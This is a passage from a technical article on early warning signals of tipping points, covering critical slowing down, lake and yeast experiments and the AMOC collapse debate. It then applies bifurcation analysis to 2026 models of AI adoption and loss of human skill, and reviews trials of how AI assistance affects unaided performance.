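In a short time dt, recovery shrinks u by a fraction k·dt. This shrinks the square of u, and so its variance v, by a fraction 2k·dt, while the noise adds σ²dt. The variance thus follows dv/dt = σ² − 2kv and settles at

v = σ²/(2k)

For the normal form dx/dt = r + x², where k = 2√(−r), these formulas give:

| Parameter r | Recovery rate k | Variance, in units of σ² | Autocorrelation at Δt = 1 |
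|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| −0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| −0.04 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.67 |
| −0.01 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.82 |

The variance rises tenfold between the first row and the last, but most of the rise comes late. At r = −0.25, three quarters of the way from −1 to 0, the variance has only doubled.

Analysts usually look at both indicators because each can mislead by itself. If the weather over a lake becomes more erratic, σ increases and the variance rises, even though the lake recovers as fast as before. The autocorrelation doesn't depend on σ, but it rises if the shocks start to last longer.

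The formulas also assume that fluctuations are small compared with the distance to the basin boundary. With σ = 0.1, the standard deviation at r = −0.01 would be 0.16, and the boundary is only 0.2 away from the stable state. A system that noisy would probably tip before the signal reached its strongest point.

### From a time series to a warning

An analyst with a single record first has to remove the trend, because a drifting average increases the measured variance. A steady drift of D across the period adds D²/12 to the variance. If the true fluctuations have a variance of 1, a drift of 3 raises the measured variance to 1.75.

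Removing the trend can also remove the warning signal, because fluctuations become slower near a fold and slow fluctuations look like a trend. In *Predicting tipping points*, Lohmann (2026) simulated the normal form 10,000 times while the parameter moved from −1 to 1 in 15 time units. Variance and autocorrelation calculated across the runs rose strongly before the jump. They rose far less when he calculated them within each run, and less still when he subtracted a straight line from each stretch of data.

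Next, the analyst chooses a window, slides it along the record, and computes the indicators at each position. According to a formula in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023), the relative error of a variance estimated from a window of length T is about √(2/(kT)), where 1/k is the recovery time. The error is 20% for a window of 50 recovery times and 10% for a window of 200. Near the fold, k is small, so the same precision needs a longer window, but a longer window also mixes old conditions with new ones.

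The last step is to check whether a rise in the indicators could be due to chance. Neighbouring windows share most of their data, so their indicator values are correlated, and an indicator can climb smoothly for a long time in a system that isn't changing. Analysts commonly simulate many records from a null model, in which the recovery rate stays constant, and count how often they show an equally strong rise. The result depends on the null model, which the analyst also chooses.

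These choices can change the result. *Early warning of climate tipping points from critical slowing down* (Lenton, Livina and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed three ancient climate records and three model simulations to test how the results depended on averaging the data, the method of removing the trend, and the window length. It did find robust slowing before one abrupt warming at the end of the last ice age. *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* (van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra, 2024) found that the standard indicators were sensitive to which years before a simulated collapse were analysed. An analyst who tries many combinations and reports the most striking one can no longer rely on the stated significance level.

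### Tests in yeast and in a lake

Dai and colleagues avoided most of these difficulties in the yeast experiment, where they had already located the fold. At each dilution factor, they kept at least 46 replicate populations under constant conditions, waited for them to settle, and compared them over five days. They therefore had no trend to remove and could use the replicates instead of a long record.

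The standard deviation of population density more than doubled towards the fold. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, rose more than fourfold, partly because the mean was falling. Both began to rise substantially at a dilution factor of about 1,000, well before the fold, which was beyond 1,600. The autocorrelation time, which in theory equals 1/k, rose from less than two days to more than a week. These results roughly agree with the formulas, which predict that variance and autocorrelation time grow by the same factor if σ stays the same. Variance grew more than fourfold, and autocorrelation time grew more than three and a half times.

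Skewness, which measures how lopsided the fluctuations are, showed no systematic change. Some theorists had proposed changes in skewness as another warning signal, but simulations by Dai and colleagues suggest that such a change would be undetectable with this number of populations.

In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) tried the method on a whole ecosystem. Peter Lake in Michigan contained mostly small fish that eat tiny animals, which in turn eat algae. The researchers added 42 adult largemouth bass, a predator, in three batches during 2008 and 2009. The bass produced almost 1,300 young in 2009. By August 2010 the food web resembled that of neighbouring Paul Lake, a bass-dominated lake that the researchers left alone for comparison.

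The researchers measured chlorophyll daily and computed the indicators over the preceding 28 days. They had tried windows of 14 to 42 days, and those shorter than about 20 days gave noisy results. In Peter Lake, variance was high for most of 2009 and early 2010, and autocorrelation was close to 1 for several weeks in both summers. The warning came more than a year before the food web had finished changing.

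As a check, Carpenter and colleagues fitted each lake's record with a linear model that allows bursts of variance and tested whether any pattern remained. The p-value was 0.011 for Peter Lake and 0.184 for Paul Lake. This is evidence that something nonlinear happened in Peter Lake, but it doesn't show that the lake crossed a fold, and they say they don't know the mechanism. The signals appeared after the change had started but before it was complete.

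Carpenter and colleagues designed the experiment to make detection as easy as possible, with slow forcing, frequent sampling and an undisturbed neighboring lake. Carpenter says in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse* that such intense monitoring may be impractical for many threatened ecosystems.

### The dispute over the Atlantic circulation

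The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, or AMOC, is a system of currents that carries warm, salty water north. The salt makes the water dense enough to sink once it has cooled, and the sinking keeps the currents going. Meltwater and rain dilute the salt, which can weaken the currents so that they carry less salt north. This feedback could in principle lead to a collapse. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) considers a collapse before 2100 very unlikely, but *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* notes that the panel no longer has high confidence in this.

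Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen tried to estimate when the AMOC would collapse. Continuous measurements of it began only in 2004, so they used sea surface temperatures south of Greenland from 1870 to 2020 as a substitute. To remove global warming from the record, they subtracted twice the rise in the global average. Around 1970, variance and autocorrelation left the range expected of an unchanging system. They assumed that the AMOC follows the normal form of a fold and that its parameter had moved towards the fold at a steady rate since 1924, and they extrapolated this trend to get a tipping date.

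The published estimate of the collapse date has since changed. Scimex's *The Atlantic Ocean current could collapse by 2050* gives the original range as 2025 to 2095. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2025), in *Author Correction*, fixed a coding error, which moved the central estimate by eight years to 2065, with a 95% confidence interval of 2037 to 2109. Subtracting the global average once instead of twice gives 2123, with an interval of 2075 to 2288. They prefer to subtract it twice because that best matches more direct estimates of the circulation.

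The confidence interval is narrow partly because it doesn't account for the possibility that the model is wrong. They computed it by simulating their fitted model 1,000 times and estimating the tipping date from each simulation, so it covers only random variation within the model.

Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, tested that possibility by simulating 10,000 records of a linear system that cannot tip, with a drifting average and shocks that gradually became longer lasting. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's method predicted a tipping date for every record. A simpler method that extrapolates autocorrelation did so for about three quarters. A third method, which allows for longer-lasting shocks, did so for about half, as expected when random error makes a flat trend appear to rise as often as fall.

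When the simulated system did have a fold and met all the assumptions, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's method performed best of the three. But its estimated tipping dates were too early when the shocks lasted longer, and it was also biased when the parameter's approach to the fold slowed down. Ben-Yami and colleagues point out that a steady approach is doubtful for the AMOC. The warming effect of carbon dioxide has grown roughly linearly since 1850, but it would continue to do so only if fossil fuel use grew rapidly.

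According to Terra Daily, researchers' estimates of when the AMOC would tip ranged from 2050 to 8065, depending on the temperature record and the part of the ocean they used. I take this to mean that we cannot determine the date from the available data.

 

Ben-Yami and colleagues accept that early warning signals in past data can show whether a system has become less stable, and one of them, Niklas Boers, had earlier reported such signals for the AMOC. Lohmann separately questions whether those signals are real, calling the current evidence highly uncertain because neighbouring parts of the ocean show both rising and falling variability. In several climate models, the strength of the AMOC itself shows no statistical warning signs before the AMOC collapses.

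The warning signal may depend on which variable is measured. The fit by Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen implies that in the 1920s a disturbance in their temperature record shrank to 37% of its initial size within about four months. Lohmann raises the possibility that the critical process is in the deep ocean, in which case surface data might show slower recovery only when tipping is much closer.

The assumption of a fold is also in doubt. In some simple AMOC models, the circulation loses its stability in a Hopf bifurcation before it reaches the fold, and the recovery rate k then falls linearly instead of as a square root. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen in effect extend a straight line through k². If k falls linearly, a line extended at the current slope of k² reaches zero after only half the time left before the bifurcation.

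Climate simulations published in 2026 disagree about whether warming would tip the AMOC at all:

- van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, raised carbon dioxide by 0.5 parts per million a year, and the AMOC remained stable up to 5.5 degrees of warming. With faster increases it collapsed at about 2 degrees, which they interpret as rate-induced tipping.
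- Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt*, warmed their model by up to 10 degrees. The AMOC weakened almost in proportion to the warming and recovered promptly when the model cooled, so they found no tipping.

Some researchers now look for warnings in the physics of the circulation instead of in general statistics. Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra propose watching how much fresh water the AMOC carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic, and conclude that the AMOC is on course to tip. *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse* (van Westen and Dijkstra, 2026) describes a detailed ocean simulation in which the Gulf Stream jumped 219 kilometres north within two years, a few decades before the AMOC collapsed. Such signals have a clearer link to the mechanism, but they depend on the model being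 right, a dependence that early warning signals were supposed to avoid.

### False alarms

Slowing down does not imply that a jump is coming. The recovery rate also falls to zero at a transcritical bifurcation, where the state may change gradually, and it can fall a long way without any bifurcation. The equation from the discussion of hysteresis, dx/dt = r + ax − x³, has a single stable equilibrium for every r when a = −0.1. As r rises from −0.6 to 0, the recovery rate falls from 2.04 to 0.1. With weak noise, the variance rises about twentyfold and the autocorrelation at Δt = 1 rises from 0.13 to 0.90. This signal is stronger than the one in the table for the fold, yet the state changes smoothly and reversibly.

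Even a correct warning of a fold does not indicate how large the jump will be, because that depends on terms the normal form leaves out. Lohmann describes simulations in which the Greenland ice sheet has partly collapsed states as well as a fully collapsed one, so critical slowing down in the ice sheet could precede a partial rather than total loss of ice.

Overconfidence also comes from how researchers choose test cases. They often test indicators on records that they know end in an abrupt change. *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010), for example, says that predicting ancient climate shifts from earlier data could be a convincing test. The ecologists Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings have warned that choosing cases this way makes the method look more successful than it is.

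Noise alone can tip a system whose conditions never change. Just before tipping, such a system has usually received several shocks in the same direction, which pushed it towards the basin boundary, where recovery is weak. The end of its record therefore shows large, long-lasting deviations that look like critical slowing down. A researcher who studies only systems that collapsed will find this pattern repeatedly, even though it gave no advance warning.

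The other reason is that collapsed cases don't show how often an indicator gives false alarms. Suppose that 10 lakes out of 1,000 are about to tip, and that an indicator flags 80% of these and 10% of the others. A study of collapsed lakes would report a success rate of 80%, but a manager who monitored all 1,000 would get 8 correct warnings and 99 false ones. Real figures are hard to obtain. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) notes that ecological records of the required length and quality are rare.

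### Missed alarms

Noise-induced tipping may come without warning. In the earlier example of escape with r fixed at −0.09, the recovery rate stays at 0.6, so the expected variance and autocorrelation do not rise before the shocks that tip the system.

Rate-induced tipping can occur without the stable state becoming any weaker. In the example dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ, the recovery rate is 2√μ at every fixed value of λ. If λ changes at speed v, the state lags behind its equilibrium and recovers at the lower rate 2√(μ − v). Gradually increasing v would therefore slow recovery before v reaches its critical value, μ. If v jumps from zero to above μ, recovery does not slow beforehand.

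Fast forcing can also delay the signal at an ordinary fold. In Lohmann's simulations, autocorrelation rose clearly only after the parameter had passed the fold, though before the state had jumped. A warning then could still be useful if someone can reverse the parameter within the time the overshoot law allows. Getting an earlier warning for the AMOC might take centuries of measurement. In *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014) obtained up to 250 years' notice of a simulated collapse, but only after about 550 years of monitoring.

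### What an AI-related series would need

To apply these methods to a measure of AI use, such as the share of a profession's work done with AI, an analyst would first need a baseline period in which the measure fluctuated around a roughly constant level. Without one, there is no normal variance to compare with later variance. A share that has only ever grown has no such period, and the fluctuations left after subtracting a growth curve depend heavily on which curve the analyst picks.

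The measurements would also have to be closely spaced relative to the recovery time and continue for many recovery times. Frigerio and colleagues cite a range of half-lives for unpractised skills that includes one month. If the whole system recovered with that half-life, the recovery time 1/k would be about 1.4 months, and estimating the variance to within 20% would take about six years. A warning requires at least two such estimates, a baseline and a later one.

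The measurement method must also stay the same. A survey of 1,000 people has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points when the true share is one half, so it would hide smaller fluctuations. Sampling errors in successive surveys are unrelated, which lowers the measured autocorrelation. If the surveys grew larger over the years, the measured autocorrelation would rise even if nothing about AI use had changed.

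Finally, the control parameter, whether it is the benefit of AI or something else, would have to change slowly enough to stay nearly constant within each window of several years, but new models arrive much more often than that. Experiments with groups of AI agents could avoid this problem, because researchers can run many copies under fixed conditions and compare them, as Dai and colleagues did with yeast. Where an experimenter can safely disturb the system, timing its recovery would require far less data than waiting for random fluctuations.

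## Models of AI adoption and the loss of human skill

Most claims about tipping points in AI use come from models, not from time series of this kind. Four models published in 2026 describe people who rely on AI, lose skill and then rely on AI more. In all four, skilled people can collapse into dependence, but one model has no fold. The models also differ on whether lost skill can come back. These results follow from the models' assumptions and don't show that actual AI users behave this way.

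### A population that copies what pays

Frigerio and colleagues model a large population in which each person does a task, such as writing text or code, either unaided or with AI. The payoff from unaided work is b_h·s, where s is the person's skill. The payoff from AI-assisted work is b_a − cx, where b_a is the benefit of AI and x is the share of people who use it. The term cx represents crowding, because AI-assisted outputs resemble one another and lose value as more people produce them.

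Skill depends on practice, so an unaided worker's skill rises towards 1 and an AI user's skill decays towards a lower level η, both at rate ε. From time to time, each person looks at someone else and copies that person's way of working with a probability that increases with the difference in payoff. People also switch at random at a small rate m.

In the simplest version, people switch so often that users and non-users have nearly the same skill, and one average is enough:

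dx/dt = x(1 − x)(b_a − cx − b_h·s) + m(1 − 2x)

ds/dt = ε[1 − (1 − η)x − s]

The factor x(1 − x) is there because people can only copy someone who works differently. Once skill has settled at 1 − (1 − η)x, the advantage of AI over unaided work is

b_a − b_h + Γx, where Γ = b_h(1 − η) − c

As x goes from 0 to 1, lost skill lowers the value of unaided work by b_h(1 − η), and crowding lowers the value of AI-assisted work by c. If Γ is positive, unaided work loses more value than AI-assisted work, so every new user makes AI more attractive to the rest.

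To find the folds, we can solve for the parameter instead of the state, as with the lake. The equilibria lie on the curve

b_a = b_h − Γx + m(2x − 1)/(x(1 − x))

and a fold is a point where this curve turns round, so that its slope is zero:

−Γ + m[1/x² + 1/(1 − x)²] = 0

The bracket is smallest at x = ½, where it equals 8. If Γ is less than 8m, the slope is positive everywhere and each b_a has a single equilibrium. If Γ is greater than 8m, the curve has two folds and the system is bistable between them. Bistability therefore requires the feedback from skill loss to exceed crowding by more than 8m. Spontaneous switching makes bistability harder to reach because it pushes the population towards an even split, whichever way of working has the higher payoff.

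In their main example, b_h = 1, η = 0, c = 0.25 and m = 0.002, so Γ is 0.75 and 8m is only 0.016. Solving for the equilibria gives these shares of AI users:

| Benefit of AI, b_a | Stable, low adoption | Unstable | Stable, high adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3% | none | none |
| 0.6 | 0.5% | 53% | 99.4% |
| 0.9 | 2.4% | 11% | 99.7% |
| 1.0 | none | none | 99.7% |

The low-adoption state disappears at b_a = 0.925, when only about 5% of people use AI. Adoption then rises to nearly 100%, and average skill falls from 0.95 to almost zero. At the threshold, AI-assisted work still has a slightly lower payoff than unaided work (0.91 against 0.95), but the few people who switched spontaneously have lowered average skill enough to start the process. Unaided work returns only if b_a falls to 0.325. A temporary rise in b_a, such as a period of free access, can also cause a permanent shift if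 it lasts long enough for the population to cross the basin boundary.

The folds depend on spontaneous switching, even though its rate, m, is small. If m is zero, nobody tries AI without having seen someone else use it, so the unaided state, x = 0, is an equilibrium at every b_a. It is stable when b_a is below 1, and full adoption is stable when b_a is above 0.25. Between these values the critical mass is (b_h − b_a)/Γ, but neither end of the range is a fold. As b_a rises to 1, the critical mass shrinks to zero and meets the unaided state in a transcritical bifurcation. Adoption still jumps, because full adoption is then the only stable state.

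With a little spontaneous switching, the equation near x = 0 becomes approximately

dx/dt ≈ m + (b_a − b_h)x + Γx²

This has equilibria only if b_a is below b_h − 2√(mΓ), which is 0.923 in the example. The transcritical bifurcation has therefore become a fold at a slightly lower benefit. Some people try new tools unprompted, so the version with folds is more realistic.

### When people keep their own skill histories

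The simple theory treats everyone as equally skilled. In the full model, which Frigerio and colleagues simulated with 4,000 agents, each agent's skill depends on how it has worked in the past. Agents who now work unaided have usually done so for a while, which makes them more skilled than average. AI users compare their payoffs with those of these more skilled agents, so unaided work loses its appeal more slowly than the simple theory predicts.

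The size of the effect depends on ρ = ε/λ, where ε is the rate at which skills adapt and λ is the combined rate of switching in both directions. The average skill gap between the two groups is (1 − η)ρ/(1 + ρ), which the simulations matched closely, and the net feedback becomes

Γ_eff = b_h(1 − η)/(1 + ρ) − c

When ρ is 1, the net feedback falls from 0.75 to 0.25. The folds move to 0.96 and 0.79, so the loop narrows from 0.60 to 0.17. The loop closes when Γ_eff equals 8m, at a ρ of about 2.8. This corresponds to a skill adaptation rate ε of about 5.5 in the time units of the equations above.

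For real people, ρ is 0.69 times how long a person's choice persists, divided by the half-life of an unpractised skill. The loop would therefore close if choices persisted for about four half-lives, or four months for a skill with a half-life of one month.

The finding that faster skill loss weakens the lock-in depends on how people in the model decide. AI users with no skill left see how well a practised colleague does, not how badly they would do alone. Suppose b_a is 0.6 and nearly everyone uses AI. A deskilled user earns 0.35 with AI and would at first earn nothing without it. A fully skilled unaided worker earns 1 and would get 0.35 by switching. If both compared their own options, neither would switch, and each would stay in the state their history had produced. Frigerio and colleagues acknowledge that such a rule could change the dynamics. It would probably widen the range in which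 history matters, whereas the published model narrows it.

Persistent choices also divide the population by skill. The researchers compared three simulated populations in which about 40% of people used AI and average skill was about 0.6. Most people were close to the average at ρ = 0.03, but at ρ = 3 most were either highly skilled or almost entirely deskilled. Frequent switching prevents this split but leaves the collective lock-in strong, so a policy that reduces one problem may worsen the other.

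The split can also be used to test the model. In a steady state, the skill gap between the groups should equal the variance of skill divided by (1 − η)x(1 − x), whatever rule people use to switch. Researchers could check this with a single survey of AI use and unaided skill, as long as adoption was no longer changing much, which is a hard condition to meet at present.

### Why varied AI output makes adoption harder to reverse

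Making AI output more diverse sounds like a remedy for crowding, and for the individual user it is. In the model it also removes a brake on adoption. Frigerio and colleagues sort outputs into categories of ideas and charge a worker a cost ω when a randomly chosen competitor's output falls into the same category. If unaided work is spread evenly over all categories, the crowding coefficient is

c = ωd

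where d is the chance that two AI-assisted outputs coincide, minus the same chance for unaided outputs. For instance, if there are very many categories and AI output is spread evenly over 8 of them, d is about 1/8. If AI output is spread over 20, d is about 1/20.

With ω = 2 and ρ = 1, going from the first case to the second lowers c from 0.25 to 0.10. The upper fold barely moves, from 0.96 to 0.95, but the lower fold moves from 0.79 to 0.65. The lower fold moves more because the crowding cost is c times the share of AI users. Few people use AI at the upper fold, so the cost there is close to zero whatever c is. At the lower fold most people use AI and the cost is most of c, so reducing c lets them stay with AI at a much lower benefit.

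The calculation keeps everything else fixed, but more varied AI output might also be more useful, which would raise b_a directly. The researchers therefore don't conclude that AI output should be uniform.

They also let the crowding cost follow c·x^α instead of rising linearly. With α = 2, the cost is negligible at low adoption and rises steeply at high adoption. Taking c = 1 and ignoring spontaneous switching, the advantage of AI is b_a − 1 + x − x². At b_a = 0.85, adoption dies out if it starts below a critical mass of 18% and otherwise settles at a partial level of 82%. This partial state disappears in a fold when b_a falls to 0.75. When b_a rises to 1, the unaided state loses stability in a transcritical bifurcation rather than a fold.

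When α is less than 1, crowding rises quickly and then levels off, and adoption jumps from partial to nearly complete. In both cases Γ can be zero or negative, so the condition Γ > 8m applies only to crowding that grows in proportion to use.

### One user and one tool

A single person can have a similar loop. Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, models a user's competence s, meaning how well the person performs once the tool is taken away, and reliance x, the share of steps handed to the tool:

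ds/dt = r(1 − x)(T − s) − μxs

dx/dt = βa·σ(s_c − s)(1 − x) − [α(1 − a) + ε]x

The control parameter a is the availability of the tool, from 0 to 1. Competence grows when users perform steps themselves and erodes when they delegate them. The function σ is S-shaped and rises when competence drops below a threshold s_c, so people who are no longer good at something become much more inclined to delegate it. The remaining Greek letters and r are rate constants.

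The model has two folds. When availability rises past the upper fold, the competent state disappears and competence falls to about 0.07. Competence recovers only when availability drops below the lower fold.

Krakauer also ran the equations from different levels of prior learning, always with low initial reliance. A user who had never learned the task became dependent once availability exceeded about 0.38, and a well-trained user only above about 0.87. Both users have the same bifurcation diagram, with the same pair of folds. Each figure is the availability above which that user's starting point lies in the basin of the dependent state.

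The fold occurs because σ is steep. If people delegated at a rate that did not depend on their competence, x would settle at one value and s would follow it to a single equilibrium. As a special case, let r = μ, T = 1 and s_c = 0.5, so that competence settles at 1 − x, and let σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−kz)). Two folds then exist only if k exceeds about 6.1. At that value, the inclination to delegate rises from about 5% to 95% of its maximum as competence falls from 1 to 0. This response is not extreme, but a weaker one would make the decline gradual and reversible.

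Krakauer calls T the transparency of the tool, meaning the fraction of its workings that a user can reconstruct. A map has a high T because people can rebuild it in their heads, while satellite navigation has a low T. If T is too low, competence cannot rise above the threshold s_c, and every user becomes dependent regardless of training.

With x = 0 the equation becomes ds/dt = r(T − s), which oddly implies that experts whose competence exceeds T lose skill by practising, even if they never use the tool. The result that even the most skilled user cannot withstand an opaque tool therefore depends a good deal on how the ceiling enters the equation.

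Krakauer rates the evidence for most parts of the model as strong, but the evidence for bistability as moderate and indirect. No experiment has given the same people more access to a tool, then less, and checked whether their competence returns along a different path than it declined.

### A fold in two mental capacities

Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, leave out the decision to use AI. Their state variables are fluid reasoning X, which people use in unfamiliar situations, and accumulated knowledge Y. Without AI, and with rounded coefficients, the equations are

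dX/dt = 8.37 − 0.244X + 0.125Y

dY/dt = 2.13 − 0.155Y + 0.161X

The two capacities support each other. They settle at about 88 and 105 on a scale like that of IQ tests, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The researchers chose the coefficients to imitate ordinary ageing.

AI changes the coefficients by an amount that grows with R, the ratio of machine capability to a combined human score. In the example with a fold, AI weakens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge, which is the coefficient 0.161 in the second equation. The control parameter is the part of machine capability that does not depend on human ability. When it reaches 11.98, the stable state meets a saddle and disappears. Near this value, the recovery rate falls roughly as the square root of the parameter's distance from it, as expected at a fold.

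If R were constant, the equations would be linear and have just one equilibrium. The fold exists because human decline raises R, which strengthens the effect of AI and causes further decline. Solving the equations at the fold puts reasoning at about 51, more than three standard deviations below the mean, and knowledge at about 33, more than four below. Machine capability has also fallen to about 34, compared with the researchers' benchmark of 52 for an actual frontier model, because the equations make it depend partly on human ability. The fold is hard to read as a forecast because it requires such a deep decline in people, and a decline in AI as well.

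The fold also depends on a strong assumption about AI's effects. If AI changes only the contribution of reasoning to knowledge, a fold first appears when very capable AI would reduce that contribution by 123%, which means reasoning would destroy knowledge instead of adding to it. If AI instead weakens the support that knowledge gives to reasoning, the threshold is 261%. Jolakoski and colleagues varied these effects instead of estimating them from data. When the effects are positive, AI raises both capacities in the same equations.

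Beyond the fold, no equilibrium with positive knowledge remains. Knowledge moves toward meaningless values, like the fish stock with a constant catch, so the model shows that stability is lost but not what state follows. The published analysis also gives no return threshold, so it supports a fold within the model but not a hysteresis loop like the one in the adoption model.

### A threshold that is not a fold

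The hardest model to classify is the one by Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*. They report a critical AI capability of about 0.85, beyond which human capability collapses abruptly and almost irreversibly. With s for human capability, x for the share of work people delegate and K for the capability of AI, their equations are

ds/dt = α(s + 0.01)(1 − s)(1 − x) − βsx

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[γ(K − s) + δx]

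People learn by practising, and they learn faster if they already have some skill. Delegation grows when AI is more capable than they are, and social pressure, the δ term, adds to this growth.

The autonomous state, s = 1 and x = 0, is an equilibrium at every K. After a small increase in delegation, it recovers at a rate of γ(1 − K), which falls linearly to zero at K = 1, where the state loses stability in a transcritical bifurcation. The fully dependent state, s = 0 and x = 1, is stable at every K. Even if K fell to zero, people in this state would keep delegating because everyone else does. A change in AI capability can therefore cause a collapse that no later change in capability can reverse.

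The 0.85 figure comes from simulations of many individuals subject to random disturbances and an AI that failed 5% of the time. Park and colleagues ran the simulations at 50 values of K and took the one at which average capability fell most steeply. Average capability was above 0.80 for K below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at K = 0.85 and 0.16 at K = 0.90. They explain that noise tips individuals before K reaches 1, so 0.85 is not a bifurcation point. The value ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 depending on the parameters, and it may also depend on the strength of the noise and the length of the runs.

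A small change to the equations would produce a real fold. As in the adoption model, the transcritical bifurcation depends on the assumption that nobody delegates unprompted. If we add spontaneous switching, m(1 − 2x), with m = 0.002, and set α, β and γ to 1 and δ to 0.5, the autonomous state disappears in a fold at K ≈ 0.89. The constants are only illustrative, and it is a coincidence that they give a value close to the published figure. The model's transcritical threshold still offers little reassurance, since a slightly more realistic version has a fold and collapses sooner.

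The claim of near-irreversibility holds up less well. Park and colleagues argue that even complete removal of AI cannot restore lost capability, because people with almost no skill learn very slowly. They put the recovery time at about 1/(0.01α), or 100/α. But with x held at zero, the first equation becomes

ds/dt = α(s + 0.01)(1 − s)

Starting from s = 0, capability reaches one half after about 4.6/α, roughly a twentieth of that time. Learning starts slowly but speeds up as skill returns. In this model, lost skill comes back once people practise, but someone has to stop them from delegating, and recovery could still take a long time if α is small.

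The researchers also estimate K for actual AI systems by dividing their benchmark scores by those of human experts. This gives 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. They cap each ratio at 1, the value of K at the bifurcation, so by this measure AI could reach the bifurcation but never pass it. The benchmark ratio also differs from the K in the equations, which determines whether a person finds delegating worthwhile.

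### Interventions that remove the fold

In the model by Frigerio and colleagues, AI tools that keep users practising directly weaken the reinforcing feedback by raising η, the skill that survives constant AI use. In their main example, the fold disappears if η exceeds 0.73 in the simple theory, or about 0.47 when ρ is 1.

Smaller improvements in the tools would do little to delay the tipping of a population that still works unaided, but they would make the tipping much easier to reverse. In the simple theory, raising η from 0 to 0.3 moves the upper fold only from 0.925 to about 0.94, while the lower fold moves from 0.325 to about 0.61.

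Rewarding distinctive work raises ω and with it the crowding cost. To remove the fold, c would have to rise from 0.25 to 0.98 in the simple theory, or to about 0.48 when ρ is 1. Removing the fold makes adoption gradual and reversible, but it does not protect skill. For example, with η = 0, c = 1.2 and b_a = 1.1, the population settles with half its members using AI and an average skill of one half.

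With retained practice, when η = 0.8, c = 0.25 and b_a = 1.2, nearly everyone uses AI but average skill is still about 0.8. Retained practice is therefore the better of the two if the aim is to preserve human ability and not just to avoid a sudden jump.

In Krakauer's model, a steep threshold in people's inclination to delegate creates the fold. Teaching a skill before people get the tool doesn't change that threshold, but it starts them in the basin of the competent state. This protects them only while the tool's availability stays below the upper fold, so even a well-trained person can lose the skill if the tool becomes available all the time. More transparent tools raise the ceiling on competence and can keep the competent state from disappearing at moderate availability.

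Park and colleagues propose that people do 20% of tasks without AI, which in their simulations preserved 92% more capability than the baseline. Their equations suggest a condition for this. If delegation stays at 80% and we neglect the small constant 0.01, capability settles at

s = 1 − 4β/α

This is positive only if people learn more than four times as fast as they forget. If they learn ten times as fast, they keep 60% of full capability. Below four times, the required practice cannot prevent an almost complete loss. The researchers' fit to international school test scores puts this ratio at about 3, with a wide margin of error, so a 20% rule might be too weak for some skills and more than enough for others.

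## Evidence on AI adoption and skill loss

These models describe real people only if four things are true: using AI lowers people's unaided skill, lower skill makes them use AI more, this loop is strong enough to create two stable states, and people stay dependent after conditions return to what they were. Researchers have tested the first far more than the other three.

### Does using AI lower unaided skill?

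*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. The trial ran for four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023 and covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with textbooks and notes, and another used GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface. A third used GPT Tutor, which drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers (Knowledge at Wharton, *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*).

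Practice scores were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. When the students then worked without AI, those who had used GPT Base got grades 17% lower than the control group, while GPT Tutor largely avoided this effect. The students were still learning the material, so the lower grades show that the GPT Base users learned less, not that they lost a skill they already had.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments that tested a total of 1,222 adults on material most of them had learned at school. Some participants could ask GPT-5 for help until the researchers removed access without warning. Everyone attempted the same last three problems without help.

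| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after AI | Solved, control | Skipped after AI | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The estimate in the first row is probably too high. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but people with AI could reach three by copying answers, so the rule removed weak participants mainly from the control group. The second experiment used an unaided pretest instead. The gap in solved problems fell from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

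It is also unlikely that anyone forgot how to add fractions in a session of about 15 minutes. Participants had missed some practice, and they may have put in less effort because their pay did not depend on correct answers. Liu and colleagues think that quick answers from AI make unaided work feel slower and harder. That effect could matter a lot in daily life, but it is different from the gradual decay of skill in the models.

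The best-known evidence from experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, where AI can mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The study compared 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI, some in the three months before the centres introduced it and the rest in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). As the review points out, the study did not randomise doctors or patients, so a change in the mix of patients or a seasonal effect could explain some of the drop.

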